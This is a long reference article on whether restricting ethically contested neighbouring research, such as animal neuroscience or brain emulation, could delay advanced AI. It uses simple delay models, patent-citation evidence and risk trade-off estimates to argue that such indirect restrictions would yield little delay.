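# Slowing AI by Restricting Other Research on Ethical Grounds

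## The idea of slowing AI by restricting other research

Artificial intelligence (AI) draws on other fields. Its developers run their programs on chips that came from physics and electrical engineering, train them on text and pictures that other people made, and have sometimes borrowed ideas from neuroscience. Some writers who think advanced AI is dangerous have therefore asked whether restricting these other fields could delay it. They have in mind restrictions that have their own ethical justification, such as protecting patients, laboratory animals or authors, and that need not mention AI.

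An **ethical restriction** is a limit on what research people may do, fund or publish that its supporters justify by pointing to a wrong or harm to research subjects, animals, rights holders or the public. A **neighbouring field** is a field outside AI whose results, tools or materials AI developers use or might use. The definition includes possible uses because useful connections between fields are hard to see in advance. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Soviet military censors saw no reason to stop him from publishing the work. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

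### Differential progress

The reasoning behind the idea goes back to *Existential Risks*, a paper on threats to human survival by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002). He doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are too many independent powers and they cannot watch everything. For a few technologies, such as self-replicating nanobots, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people could affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to be developed before biological weapons. This strategy is also called **differential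 progress**.

A restriction on research can shorten the time the world is exposed to a dangerous technology if it delays that technology more than the defence against it. Suppose the technology would arrive in 2040 and the defence in 2045, leaving the world unprotected for five years. A restriction that delays only the dangerous technology by three years would cut this gap to two years, but one that delays both by three years would only make the same five-year gap start later. Restricting a neighbouring field can easily delay both, since the same results may contribute to the danger and the defence.

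Bostrom later named his pessimistic premise the **technological completion conjecture**. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Sandberg traces the conjecture to a 2009 paper, and it reappears in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the forum essay *Differential technological development* quotes at length. If the conjecture is true, no restriction can keep an important technology away for ever, but when the technology comes, who develops it and in what circumstances remain open. Bostrom argued that these factors shape a technology's impact, and that governments can alter them by starting or stopping funding. As a historical example, Sandberg says that little required vaccines to come after long sea voyages, and that had they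 come before, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World.

Scientists often object to proposed funding cuts by saying that somebody else will do the work anyway. In passages from *Superintelligence* included in *Differential technological development*, Bostrom observed that almost nobody raises this objection when a government proposes to *increase* funding, though it would apply equally well. He suspected self-interest, but he also saw a more respectable explanation. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that develops it and imposes a larger total harm on everybody. A government that believes others will develop it regardless expects the harm in either case, and so may as well collect the benefit. If every government reasons this way, they all develop the technology, which makes their belief true.

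None of this shows that AI is one of the technologies to slow. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds, among the technologies to *hasten*. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point, and that meanwhile it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between destructive nanotechnology and the defences against it. Anyone who wants AI to come later must therefore believe that a delay removes more risk than it prolongs. Sandberg reports that people who work on AI safety still widely debate this question.

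In *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter on the prospect of rapidly self-improving AI, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) argued for "differential intellectual progress", a term that covers philosophy and basic science as well as technology. They wanted progress on AI safety problems to outpace progress on AI capability, so that safe superhuman AI would come before superhuman AI of any arbitrary kind. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) quote this definition in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at or above the human level across most domains), but add that we do not know which kinds of progress to slow. Better communication networks, for example, might give a dangerous AI more machines to reach, or might be more resistant to attack. Some writers even favour building AGI early, while hardware is still primitive enough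 to keep progress gradual. They argue that if only software were delayed, cheap computing power would accumulate and the eventual advance could be more abrupt.

In a later paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Sandberg, tried to apply the principle to ordinary science policy. They distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture modifies a power station; defensive technologies protect against it without changing it; and substitute technologies, such as solar power, deliver the same benefit with less risk. Using any of these to reorder development requires being able to foresee effects and change timing, and they claim only that both are sometimes possible. In his own chapter, Sandberg thinks that speeding up protective technologies deserves more investigation than slowing risky ones.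 Attempts at control have a mixed record, and researchers resist cuts but welcome grants. Restricting related research to delay AI would rely on slowing a risky technology, the approach in which he has less confidence.

### The legal, funder and publication routes

Sandberg's chapter gives examples of three ways to restrict research. The *legal route* is to ban it, as most countries did with human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. The *funder route* is to refuse to pay for it, as the US Congress did in 1996 when it passed the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which bars federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. The *publication route* is to keep its results from circulating, as under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1952, which lets the government impose secrecy on patents whose disclosure would damage national security. Sandberg reports that these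 secrecy orders reduced further invention even where the government later lifted them.

Each route can be evaded through relocation or substitution. **Relocation** means moving restricted work to another country, institution or funder. Embryo research in the United States, for example, continued with private and state funds. **Substitution** means reaching the same end by an unrestricted method or input. Relocation becomes more likely as the number of possible hosts grows, because of what Bostrom, Sandberg and a colleague called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose twenty well-meaning governments decide independently whether to allow a harmful line of work, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly allowing it. The chance that at least one allows it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

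### Early proposals for boards and treaties

People who worried about AI proposed direct controls well before today's systems existed. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a plan, co-written by Yampolskiy, for boards modelled on the institutional review boards that vet university research on human subjects. The new boards would examine how research bears on AGI. Depending on their findings, they could order supervision, limit funding, or ban the research partly or completely, while encouraging work on safety.

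The jurist Richard Posner wanted a law under which a federal board would review scientific projects in dangerous areas and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. Wilson went further and proposed an international treaty, which Sotala and Yampolskiy call possibly the most detailed proposal of its time. A body of experts would decide whether AGI, or some other line of research, gave rise to a "reasonable level of concern". If they agreed that it did, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily. The treaty would also provide for ethical oversight bodies for researchers, monitoring for abuses of dangerous technologies, and oversight of scientific publications.

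These plans target research that is itself dangerous. Posner's board and Wilson's treaty could cover fields other than AI, but only because of the risks in those fields, and neither man proposed restricting a harmless science because AI developers might learn from it. A treaty that other writers drafted in 2025 comes closer to that. Sotala and Yampolskiy generally supported regulation, mainly because they thought an arms race to build AGI was among the worst possible outcomes, but they listed serious obstacles. One country's refusal might defeat the whole scheme; nobody has drawn a clear line between AGI and ordinary software; and researchers who privately consider the rules a nuisance may follow only the letter of them.

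### Why anyone would go about it indirectly

Some of these obstacles seem smaller when the restrictions fall on other research. Regulating AI requires new institutions, whereas medicine and biology already have institutions with the power to refuse approval. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of the first case studies by the research group AI Impacts, Rick Korzekwa notes that regulators are blamed when they approve something that goes badly, get little credit when it goes well, and answer to nobody for refusing something good. They therefore lean towards refusal, which is bad for developing new medicines but could appeal to someone who wants to delay AI.

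An indirect restriction can also win support from people who have no opinion about AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation of AGI unlikely in the near future because mainstream academics did not then regard AGI as a serious threat. Someone who objects to experiments on monkeys does not have to be persuaded of anything about AI. But allies write rules for their own purposes, and the part of a field they object to may not be the part that AI developers use. Arguing for a restriction on grounds other than one's real motive also has a poor reputation. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban, and Sandberg remarks that established industries often appeal to the public interest when they argue against a competitor.

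Sandberg invokes the Collingridge dilemma, in which the people with a stake in a technology rarely know it is coming while it is still young enough to steer. A neighbouring field may offer a way to steer it at that early stage, when a few scientists can still settle what counts as respectable work. Research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, was close to taboo among climate scientists for decades. According to Korzekwa, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. He doubts that a similar taboo would work on AI, which already has a large literature and many people who have staked their careers on it. A laboratory that keeps primates is also easier for an inspector to recognise than a data centre training an AI, which Korzekwa points out may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine.

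### Von Neumann's objection

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued in *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for the magazine *Fortune* (reproduced on the website organism.earth), that suppressing one especially obnoxious form of technology would not let people escape technology's dangers. He thought the parts of technology and their underlying sciences were so intertwined that "in the long run" only stopping all technological progress would hold back any one of them.

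The connections between the sciences make it possible to slow one field by restricting another. But they also offer many paths to the same result, so closing one may only send researchers down another. Whether a restriction slows AI therefore depends on which connections AI research relies on most. Von Neumann's claim was about suppression "in the long run," so someone who wants only ten more years to prepare can fully accept it.

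AI currently advances mainly because developers train larger models on more and faster chips, find algorithms that get more out of each unit of computation, and gather or generate more training data. Restricting a neighbouring field delays AI only if it affects one of these inputs. Privacy and copyright law affect data fairly directly, but limits on neuroscience could matter only through algorithms, and only if developers still take algorithms from the brain. AI systems now contribute to AI progress too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) described companies already using them to write code, analyse research papers and produce training data. As AI systems do more of this work, developers may need less from other fields.

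### The record of restraint

People have held back particular technologies more often than von Neumann's argument would suggest. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many that were delayed, abandoned or never built. Governments gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The list also includes AI. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think", and neural networks, the basis of today's systems, may have been delayed by decades because early money and attention went to a rival approach.

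AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower test, looking for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three cases the group has investigated, with rough estimates of the value at stake.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
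|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition that grew into national movements, and accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Review boards with little incentive to approve |

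The estimates are rough, and Korzekwa's summary puts the annual cost of forgone nuclear power in some countries at tens of billions of dollars. Even the low estimates are large sums, but ethical norms or public fears, once backed by regulation, outweighed them. Limiting the use of nuclear power also limited its development. At first, each doubling of capacity cut the cost of new plants by a steady fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants, and Korzekwa argues that engineers therefore learned more slowly how to build them cheaply and safely.

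Maas warns that such a collection may miss cases of restraint, because people remember the weapons that states built, while those they declined to build are barely recorded, if at all. People also explain away the known cases by assuming that a technology nobody pursued could never have worked. He concedes that this was sometimes the reason, or at least what decision-makers believed, and that in other cases the cause was political instability or bureaucratic infighting. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". A list compiled by looking for restraint may also overstate it. Sandberg attributes the success of the cloning bans to a lack of demand for cloning, and he finds scant evidence for the Ottoman ban on printing that writers on the subject often cite.

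Korzekwa mainly doubts whether the vaccine makers were really tempted. A faster vaccine would have saved many lives, but it is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from it, and a company that forgoes a benefit to other people has not resisted much temptation. The gains from AI go more clearly to those who build it, and he mentions the $10 billion that Microsoft had recently put into OpenAI. Maas likewise finds that AI lacks, or has only weakly, the features that made restraint easier in other cases, including long development with no profitable product along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion.

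A neighbouring field may have those features even though AI does not, and this seems to me the best argument for the indirect route.

Sandberg adds that bans restrain research more easily than they restrain finished technologies, because most researchers work openly, in organisations that want to obey the law and keep their funding. None of the bans he reviewed was completely effective. An imperfect ban could still delay AI, but only if the rate of AI progress depends on the restricted field.

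## How a restriction in one field could delay advanced AI

Suppose a government bans its laboratories from doing a kind of brain experiment that AI developers have been learning from. The ban delays AI only if the laboratories obey it, nobody else takes up the work, and the world therefore produces fewer results that developers can use. The shortage must also affect developers before they have built the AI in question. If most of the effect is lost at any one of these steps, the ban will cause little delay.

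### From the rule to the date

A restriction may not cover the research that matters to AI. For example, a ban on opening monkeys' skulls would not stop researchers from scanning the brains of human volunteers.

Compliance with a research ban fails where nobody can check it. In an essay on restraining AI capabilities, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in his own name, expects a government that sincerely enforces a ban on some kind of research to deter most of it at home. He is much less hopeful about checking research in a rival country. The treaty against biological weapons had no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme for many years despite it. Data centres and specialised chips are large or rare enough for inspectors to find, but a few people working on algorithms need little that an inspector could see.

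Even if everyone in a country obeys a restriction, world output falls only by that country's share, minus any work that moves abroad. If a country produces half of the world's results in a field, its rule covers 80% of that work, and 90% of the affected researchers obey, the rule stops 36% of world output (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). If foreign researchers, or local ones using permitted methods, replace a sixth of that work, world output falls by 30%. Economists have measured the net loss for the American limits on stem cell funding of 2001 to 2009. Counting papers or experiments may overstate the loss of useful results, because laboratories that lose money or permits will probably drop their least promising projects first. It may also understate the loss, if the forbidden experiments were needed to make sense of the rest.

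AI developers can also substitute one input for another, and they have a good record of doing so. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a real pause, because fewer people would be working on them, with less computing power for experiments.

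A ban stops new results, but developers can still use everything that scientists have already published, so they may notice no difference for some years. After this **lag**, AI progress slows in proportion to the field's **dependence share**, the fraction of the rate of progress that comes from that field. How much this delays advanced AI depends on how much progress is still needed when the slowdown begins.

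### A model of slower progress

A simple model, which is this reference's own illustration, puts these quantities together. Let T be the number of years until developers would reach some capability without the restriction, and L the lag in years. Let s be the dependence share, and r the proportion by which the restriction cuts the field's world output after relocation and substitution. Then

Delay = (T − L) × sr / (1 − sr)

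and the delay is zero if L is at least T.

To derive this, assume that AI would progress at a constant speed without the restriction. The speed stays the same for the first L years, which leaves T − L years' worth of progress to make. It then falls from 1 to 1 − sr, so the remaining progress takes (T − L) / (1 − sr) years. Subtracting the original T − L years gives the formula.

The table takes a capability that is five years away and a field with a lag of two years.

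| Dependence share (s) | Cut in world output (r) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.30 | about 7 days |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | about 3 weeks |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | about 5 months |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | about 2.3 months |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 2 years |

The 0.15 assumes that relocation halves a 30% cut. The difference between the two dependence shares matters far more. If a field supplies a fiftieth of AI's progress, even ending that field completely and worldwide would delay the capability by only three weeks, so better enforcement could not extend the delay beyond that.

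The delay also depends on how much time remains before a capability arrives. With s at 0.4 and r at 0.3, a capability ten years away would come 13 months later, but one three years away would come less than two months later. An indirect restriction therefore offers the least delay to people who expect advanced AI soon, who have the strongest reason to want one. For a temporary restriction, the delay is sr multiplied by the restriction's duration, provided that its whole effect falls before the capability arrives. Two years of restriction in the same field would cause a delay of about three months, or less if scientists caught up quickly after the restriction ended.

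The model assumes that the contributions of different fields add up, so developers who lose one can continue more slowly with the others. But if a field supplied something indispensable, progress could stop until somebody found a replacement. Advanced chip manufacturing may be such a field. Carlsmith notes that it depends on a few companies, such as the Dutch machine-maker ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and that their equipment is extremely expensive and specialised.

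### Estimating dependence and lag

Patents give some idea of how much one field usually depends on another, though nobody can observe a dependence share directly. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, used 1.8 million American patents to map which technologies build on which. They counted how often the patents in each technology class cited those in every other class between 1975 and 1994, and how many years after the invention these citations came. They then combined this map with the growth of patenting in each class's "upstream" fields, those its patents tend to cite, to predict how much patenting each class would have after 1995.

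Upstream patenting explained 55% of the variation in patenting levels across technologies between 1995 and 2004. This figure overstates the influence of upstream patenting, because large fields tend to stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues considered only each field's departures from its own usual level, the figure fell to 14%. In a separate analysis of detailed classes over the whole decade, which adjusted for each class's earlier size, 10% more upstream innovation was associated with about 3.5% more patents. They also checked whether demand from downstream technologies might explain the pattern, and found that upstream connections accounted for most of it.

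These effects are concentrated in a few connections. Most citations stay within a field, and only a class's ten most important upstream classes had a clear influence on it. The effects of the next ten, and of all the rest together, were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Ideas slowly spread to other classes as they age. One year after an invention, 62% of the patents citing it belonged to the same detailed class, compared with 51% after ten years.

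These results allow a rough estimate of the dependence share. Suppose a neighbouring field supplies 5% of the outside influence on AI and a restriction cuts its output by 30%. Total upstream innovation then falls by 1.5%. If AI output falls by 3.5% for every 10% fall in upstream innovation, it drops by about 0.5%. The dependence share is therefore a little under 0.02, which means a delay of about six days in the example above. This calculation assumes that a correlation across all technologies is causal and applies to AI. The patents also predate current AI methods, whose developers often publish papers and code instead, and Acemoglu and colleagues warn that great leaps may not follow the pattern of ordinary inventions. Citation studies of AI and neuroscience bear more directly on how much AI depends on a particular field.

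Distance between fields affects the lag as well as the share. In *The Dual Frontier*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) traced the chains of citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. Of the articles that later work had cited, 80% eventually led to a patent, but the typical distance was two to four citations. Each step requires a separate piece of published work, so a result four steps away from an application may take many years to reach it. AI developers can try an idea from a machine-learning paper within days, but a discovery about neurons must usually become a theory of what the neurons compute, and then an algorithm that works on a chip, before they can use it. The fields easiest to restrict on ethical grounds, such as animal research, are therefore likely to have a small share and a long lag.

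One can also estimate the share from AI's own inputs. If computation requirements halve every eight months, algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year. If the computing power used in the largest training runs also grows fourfold a year, algorithms account for about 43% of the combined growth and computing power for 57%, measured in logarithms because the two gains multiply. Ho and colleagues put the halving time between 5 and 14 months, which would make the share of algorithms 30% to 55%. The calculation leaves out data, and the two inputs are not really independent, because researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments on large numbers of chips.

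All algorithmic research, including what AI companies do themselves, has a combined dependence share of roughly 0.4. Any outside science that influences AI only through algorithms would have a much smaller share. If brain research supplied one in twenty of the useful algorithmic ideas, its share would be about 0.02, close to the figure from patents. Chip-making has a far larger share, but few people object to it on the ethical grounds used to protect patients or monkeys.

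### AI systems that do research

The model's assumption of constant speed becomes doubtful once AI systems carry out AI research. If the pace of progress doubles every year for reasons unrelated to the restricted field, the five-month delay in the example shrinks to about two months, because developers make up the lost work much faster.

Whether AI research by AI systems weakens a restriction in this way depends on what drives the acceleration. If progress speeds up because AI becomes more capable, anything that holds back capability today also makes next year's automated researchers less capable. As long as the dependence share stays the same, each remaining stage takes longer by the same proportion, and the delay is again five months.

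The dependence share is unlikely to stay the same, however. AI systems that can invent and test thousands of algorithms may have little use for hints from biology. If developers stopped needing the restricted field after three years, the two-year lag would mean that the restriction slowed them only in the third year, and the delay would be about six weeks. But AI systems cannot produce a new chip factory by reasoning alone, and the inputs they cannot produce for themselves may become more important as everything else speeds up. Automation therefore makes restrictions on distant sciences less promising and restrictions on physical inputs more promising. It also makes the date harder to predict. Carlsmith warns that automated research could make algorithmic progress faster than it has ever been, which would also shorten T.

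### A rival path to the same capability

A neighbouring field may contribute nothing to today's AI and still offer a different way of reaching the same capability. One possibility is **whole brain emulation**, a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Restricting such a field would not slow mainstream AI research, so it would delay advanced AI only if the field would otherwise have reached that capability first.

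In a second model, also this reference's own illustration, the leading path has a constant 0.20 chance a year of producing the capability, and the rival path has a 0.01 chance. If these chances are independent and spread evenly through the year, they add up, and the expected wait is 1 divided by their sum. With both paths open, the wait is 1 / 0.21, or 4.76 years. With the rival path closed, it is 1 / 0.20, or 5 years. Closing the rival path completely and permanently therefore delays the capability by about three months on average.

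The average delay comes entirely from the cases, about one in twenty-one (0.01 / 0.21), in which the trailing path would have produced the capability first. In the others, closing that path doesn't change the arrival date. Closing the leading path would extend the expected wait from 4.76 years to 100, so restricting a trailing path is usually a poor substitute for restricting the leading one.

The delay may be even shorter than three months. The rival path may need many years of groundwork before it has any chance of success. If it could produce nothing in the first ten years, there would be only a 14% chance that the leading path had not succeeded by then, and closing the rival path would add about 12 days to the expected wait. The researchers who lose their work on the rival path may also join the leading one. If they raised its yearly chance of success from 0.20 to 0.205, they would cancel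 half of the three-month delay, and raising it to 0.21 would cancel all of it.

A trailing path matters much more when the leading one might fail. Some critics of current AI believe that larger language models will never reach the human level. If they are right, the rival path, with its yearly chance of 0.01, may be the only way to get there. It may also be the only way left if governments effectively stop the leading path. Restricting the rival would then help prevent developers from using it to get around the main ban.

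### When a delay is a gain

Delaying advanced AI helps only if people are better prepared when it arrives. For the writers who want a delay, the most important preparation is work on AI safety, especially **alignment**, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A restriction that slows this work as much as it slows progress in AI capabilities therefore does not help.

The first model can show this if safety work has its own dependence share. Suppose a restriction delays capability by five months, with s at 0.4, and the same lag applies to both kinds of work. If safety research depends on the restricted field half as much (0.2), the world has about two and a half months' more safety work when the capability arrives than it would have had without the restriction. If safety research depends on the field equally, the gain is zero. If its share is 0.6, the world has two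 and a half months' less safety work.

Neuroscience could easily be such a field. Carlsmith describes a proposal by Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) to use a long halt in AI development to increase human intelligence, so that the enhanced people could solve the alignment problem. He also suggests that understanding the brain better might help developers build AI whose thinking is less alien to us. Restricting brain research to gain time for safety would obstruct both approaches.

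A delay must also reduce the danger from AI faster than other dangers accumulate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the two using Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A *state risk*, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world stays exposed to it. A *step risk* comes with a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Waiting increases the total state risk but may make the transition safer.

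McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for other dangers, he put the total state risk at about 0.003% a year, some 300 times smaller than that yearly reduction. If these were the only other dangers, a delay of centuries would be worthwhile. But other new technologies, especially engineered pathogens, bring step risks, which on Ord's figures add up to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. A well-aligned superintelligence might help people survive these technologies, so delaying it until after one of them arrives could do more harm than good. All of these numbers are guesses, as McAleese says of his own, and the result depends mostly on how much each year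 of alignment research is assumed to reduce the risk from AI.

Carlsmith reaches a similar view more simply. He assumes a 0.1% chance each year that a non-AI catastrophe will destroy civilisation, and a 0.75% chance each year that an average living person will die. Even if a safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points, for someone who cares mainly about humanity's future, or about 1 percentage point, for someone who cares mainly about people alive now. He thinks the first few years of a delay would easily meet this threshold, because researchers would start with the easiest problems, but he is less sure about later years. Bostrom, focusing on people alive now, concluded in 2026 that even a perfectly managed delay should generally last no more than a few years.

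Both calculations compare one year of waiting with one year of additional safety work. An indirect restriction yields much less safety work for the same delay if it also slows safety research. In the example where safety depends on the restricted field half as much as capability does, the five-month delay yields two and a half months of extra safety work. At McAleese's rate, that work lowers the risk from AI by 0.2 percentage points, while at Carlsmith's rate the delay adds 0.04 points of other risk. The result is still a net reduction in risk, but for a field with a dependence share of 0.02, the reduction would be less than 0.02 percentage points even if safety research were not slowed at all.

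One must weigh this against the value of the restricted science. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good, through higher incomes and better health, as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. He then considers how dangerous new science would have to be to cancel these benefits, focusing mainly on man-made viruses. If there were no danger of civilisation ending, faster science would be worthwhile unless the new dangers it created killed more than about 0.15% of the population each year. He takes his forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people, half of them experts and half people with a record of accurate forecasting, debated such risks. Both groups expected far fewer deaths than this threshold.

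The risk of extinction makes the answer less clear. The experts rated it about 140 times as likely as the skilled forecasters did. In one version of Clancy's model, somebody who accepts the experts' figures and values the long-term future at more than 100 years of the world's present welfare should not want science to go faster. Restricting dangerous biology might therefore be justified, though more for the sake of biological safety than to delay AI. Clancy notes that academics still make most of the fundamental advances in the life sciences, while major laboratories outside universities drive progress in AI. Ethics boards and public funders have most of their power over academics, so using them to slow science in general would hold back a good deal of medical progress and delay AI very little.

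The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who must control a firm as it scales up a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful. People learn about the technology partly by using it more widely and partly by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. In the model, scaling up is irreversible, so learning through wider use is risky, while waiting postpones the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about the harm or gain more from success.

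Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's best worst-case guarantee comes from an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the firm may go in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose herself if the firm had no private knowledge. A better-informed firm may stay below the cap to wait for news, and they show that society then does at least as well as if the firm had followed the cap. Under slightly stronger assumptions, this is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. The results still hold if people can make the technology safer over time, as advocates of a delay hope.

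Restricting a neighbouring field is a poor way to control the pace of AI development, mainly because the effect is delayed. If a regulator learned today that AI was more dangerous than expected, and then restricted a field whose results take two years to influence AI, she would see no effect for two years. If she learned instead that AI was safe, she could lift the restriction, but she could not immediately recover the results it had prevented. She might not control the restriction at all, since an ethics committee relaxes its rules when the treatment of patients or animals improves, whatever is happening in AI. Carlsmith argues that any system of restraint should include a way to approve the next stage of development once it is safe enough, and restrictions with another purpose have no such procedure.

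A final objection is that computing power accumulates during a delay, a situation known as a **hardware overhang**. McAleese worries more about how many people could then build a superintelligence than about a sudden leap. As chips became cheaper, more organisations could afford to build one, making coordination harder and a race easier to start. Small laboratories might have no safety staff and would be harder for inspectors to find. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build one.

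This is a serious objection to a complete halt in AI training while chip-making continues. It is weaker against a restriction that only reduces the supply of ideas, because developers keep using new chips as fast as they can buy them, leaving little computing power idle. The overhang would return if the missing ideas were indispensable, because chips would keep getting cheaper until somebody supplied the ideas, and many laboratories could then apply them at once. Slowing the improvement of chips would avoid the problem. McAleese thinks this might be beneficial but expects it to be difficult, because chip manufacturers have strong incentives to keep improving their products.

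## Brain emulation and brain-inspired AI

Brain research could bring advanced AI closer even if nobody ever completes a whole brain emulation. AI developers might use what emulation researchers learn, years before anyone could emulate a person. A critic of this research argued in 2026 that this outcome is more likely, and that work towards emulation is therefore harmful by default. Many people who favour emulation do so because they expect it to be safer than other AI, so the dispute is largely between people who are worried about AI safety.

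### What an emulation would need

To emulate a brain, researchers must know how its neurons are connected. **Connectomics** is the mapping of neurons and their connections. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons joined by 170 trillion synapses. Even a perfect map would not be enough to run an emulation, because researchers must also know the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change with experience.

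*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reviews progress on mapping and emulating brains. Scientists have had the complete wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades, but nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. The best simulation crawls like one but cannot learn. Researchers finished mapping the adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, but nobody has yet mapped a mouse's. With current electron microscopes, scanning a mouse brain would take about 80 microscope-years. A human brain is some 2,400 times larger and would take about 190,000 microscope-years, though newer methods may cut this to 16,000.

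The rules governing how neurons behave and change may be harder to obtain than the map of their connections. Biologists understand fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds. But learning over hours and days depends on proteins and gene activity, which nobody can follow synapse by synapse in a living brain because the microscopes that resolve synapses destroy the tissue. An emulation that leaves out these processes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories.

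The 175-page *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which had 41 expert contributors, is the fullest survey of the field. In an accompanying article for Asimov Press, Max Schons guessed that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a first human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He assumed that researchers would first succeed with a much smaller brain, and he acknowledged that his date for a human emulation could be 20 to 50 years too early.

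### Partial emulations

The critic first argues that scientists will gain access to the brain piece by piece, because some parts are deep and others shallow, some cell types are rare, and some processes take milliseconds while others take days. Long before they can emulate a person, they may have an accurate model of a single neuron over long periods, or of a small patch of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which is involved in learning and reasoning. The critic calls these models **partial brain emulations**, and also uses the term for the methods and tools that would let someone make them.

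Some of these pieces must be powerful. People can do science and build machines because of particular algorithms in their brains, and an emulation that thinks like a person must contain those algorithms. A project that is close to a whole emulation has therefore already put some of them into a computer. An AI company could use them even if the resulting system didn't resemble any particular person. For example, it could take a working model of mouse cortex, build a far larger version, and train it like any other AI system while the emulation researchers were still working on the parts they lacked.

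Brain emulation research offers a safety benefit only when it is nearly complete. People expect to trust an emulation because it would be a human being with human values, but one that lacks some of the brain's systems may be intelligent without being humane. The critic thinks that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be excellent, but that solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. A research programme that makes any progress will most likely stop somewhere in that range.

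Supporters of emulation sometimes answer that they don't need to understand every mechanism, because machine learning could fill the gaps by training the model until its output matches recorded brain activity or behaviour. Critics reply that training may find an algorithm that produces the same output but works differently from the brain's. Such a system might match a person for thirty seconds, then diverge because it learns differently from a human. The project would have made its emulation more capable but less human, and shown AI companies how to do the same.

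The critic does not believe any real project could copy a brain without revealing general principles that AI developers could use. The critic accepts that this is logically possible, since researchers with a perfect scanner could record every atom and simulate them all without understanding how the brain works. But in practice they would need small emulations to test their methods, and anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. Copying only the fast electrical signals would avoid revealing how brains learn, but the critic thinks the result, a person emulated for only thirty seconds, would be about as useful as a current language model.

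The critic considers it somewhat implausible that a single well-funded project could offer better protection by keeping everything secret until it had a complete human emulation. The project would need many staff for many years, and staff change jobs. Outsiders can also learn a good deal just from the news that a method works.

The critic admits to being far from an expert in neuroscience and to having formed these opinions recently, and names several conditions under which the argument would fail:

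- Emulation turns out to be fairly easy, or progress jumps from almost nothing to a complete human emulation.
- An emulation of electrical activity alone, without learning, is easy to make and useful.
- Some branches of the work, perhaps connectomics, help without revealing the brain's learning algorithm.
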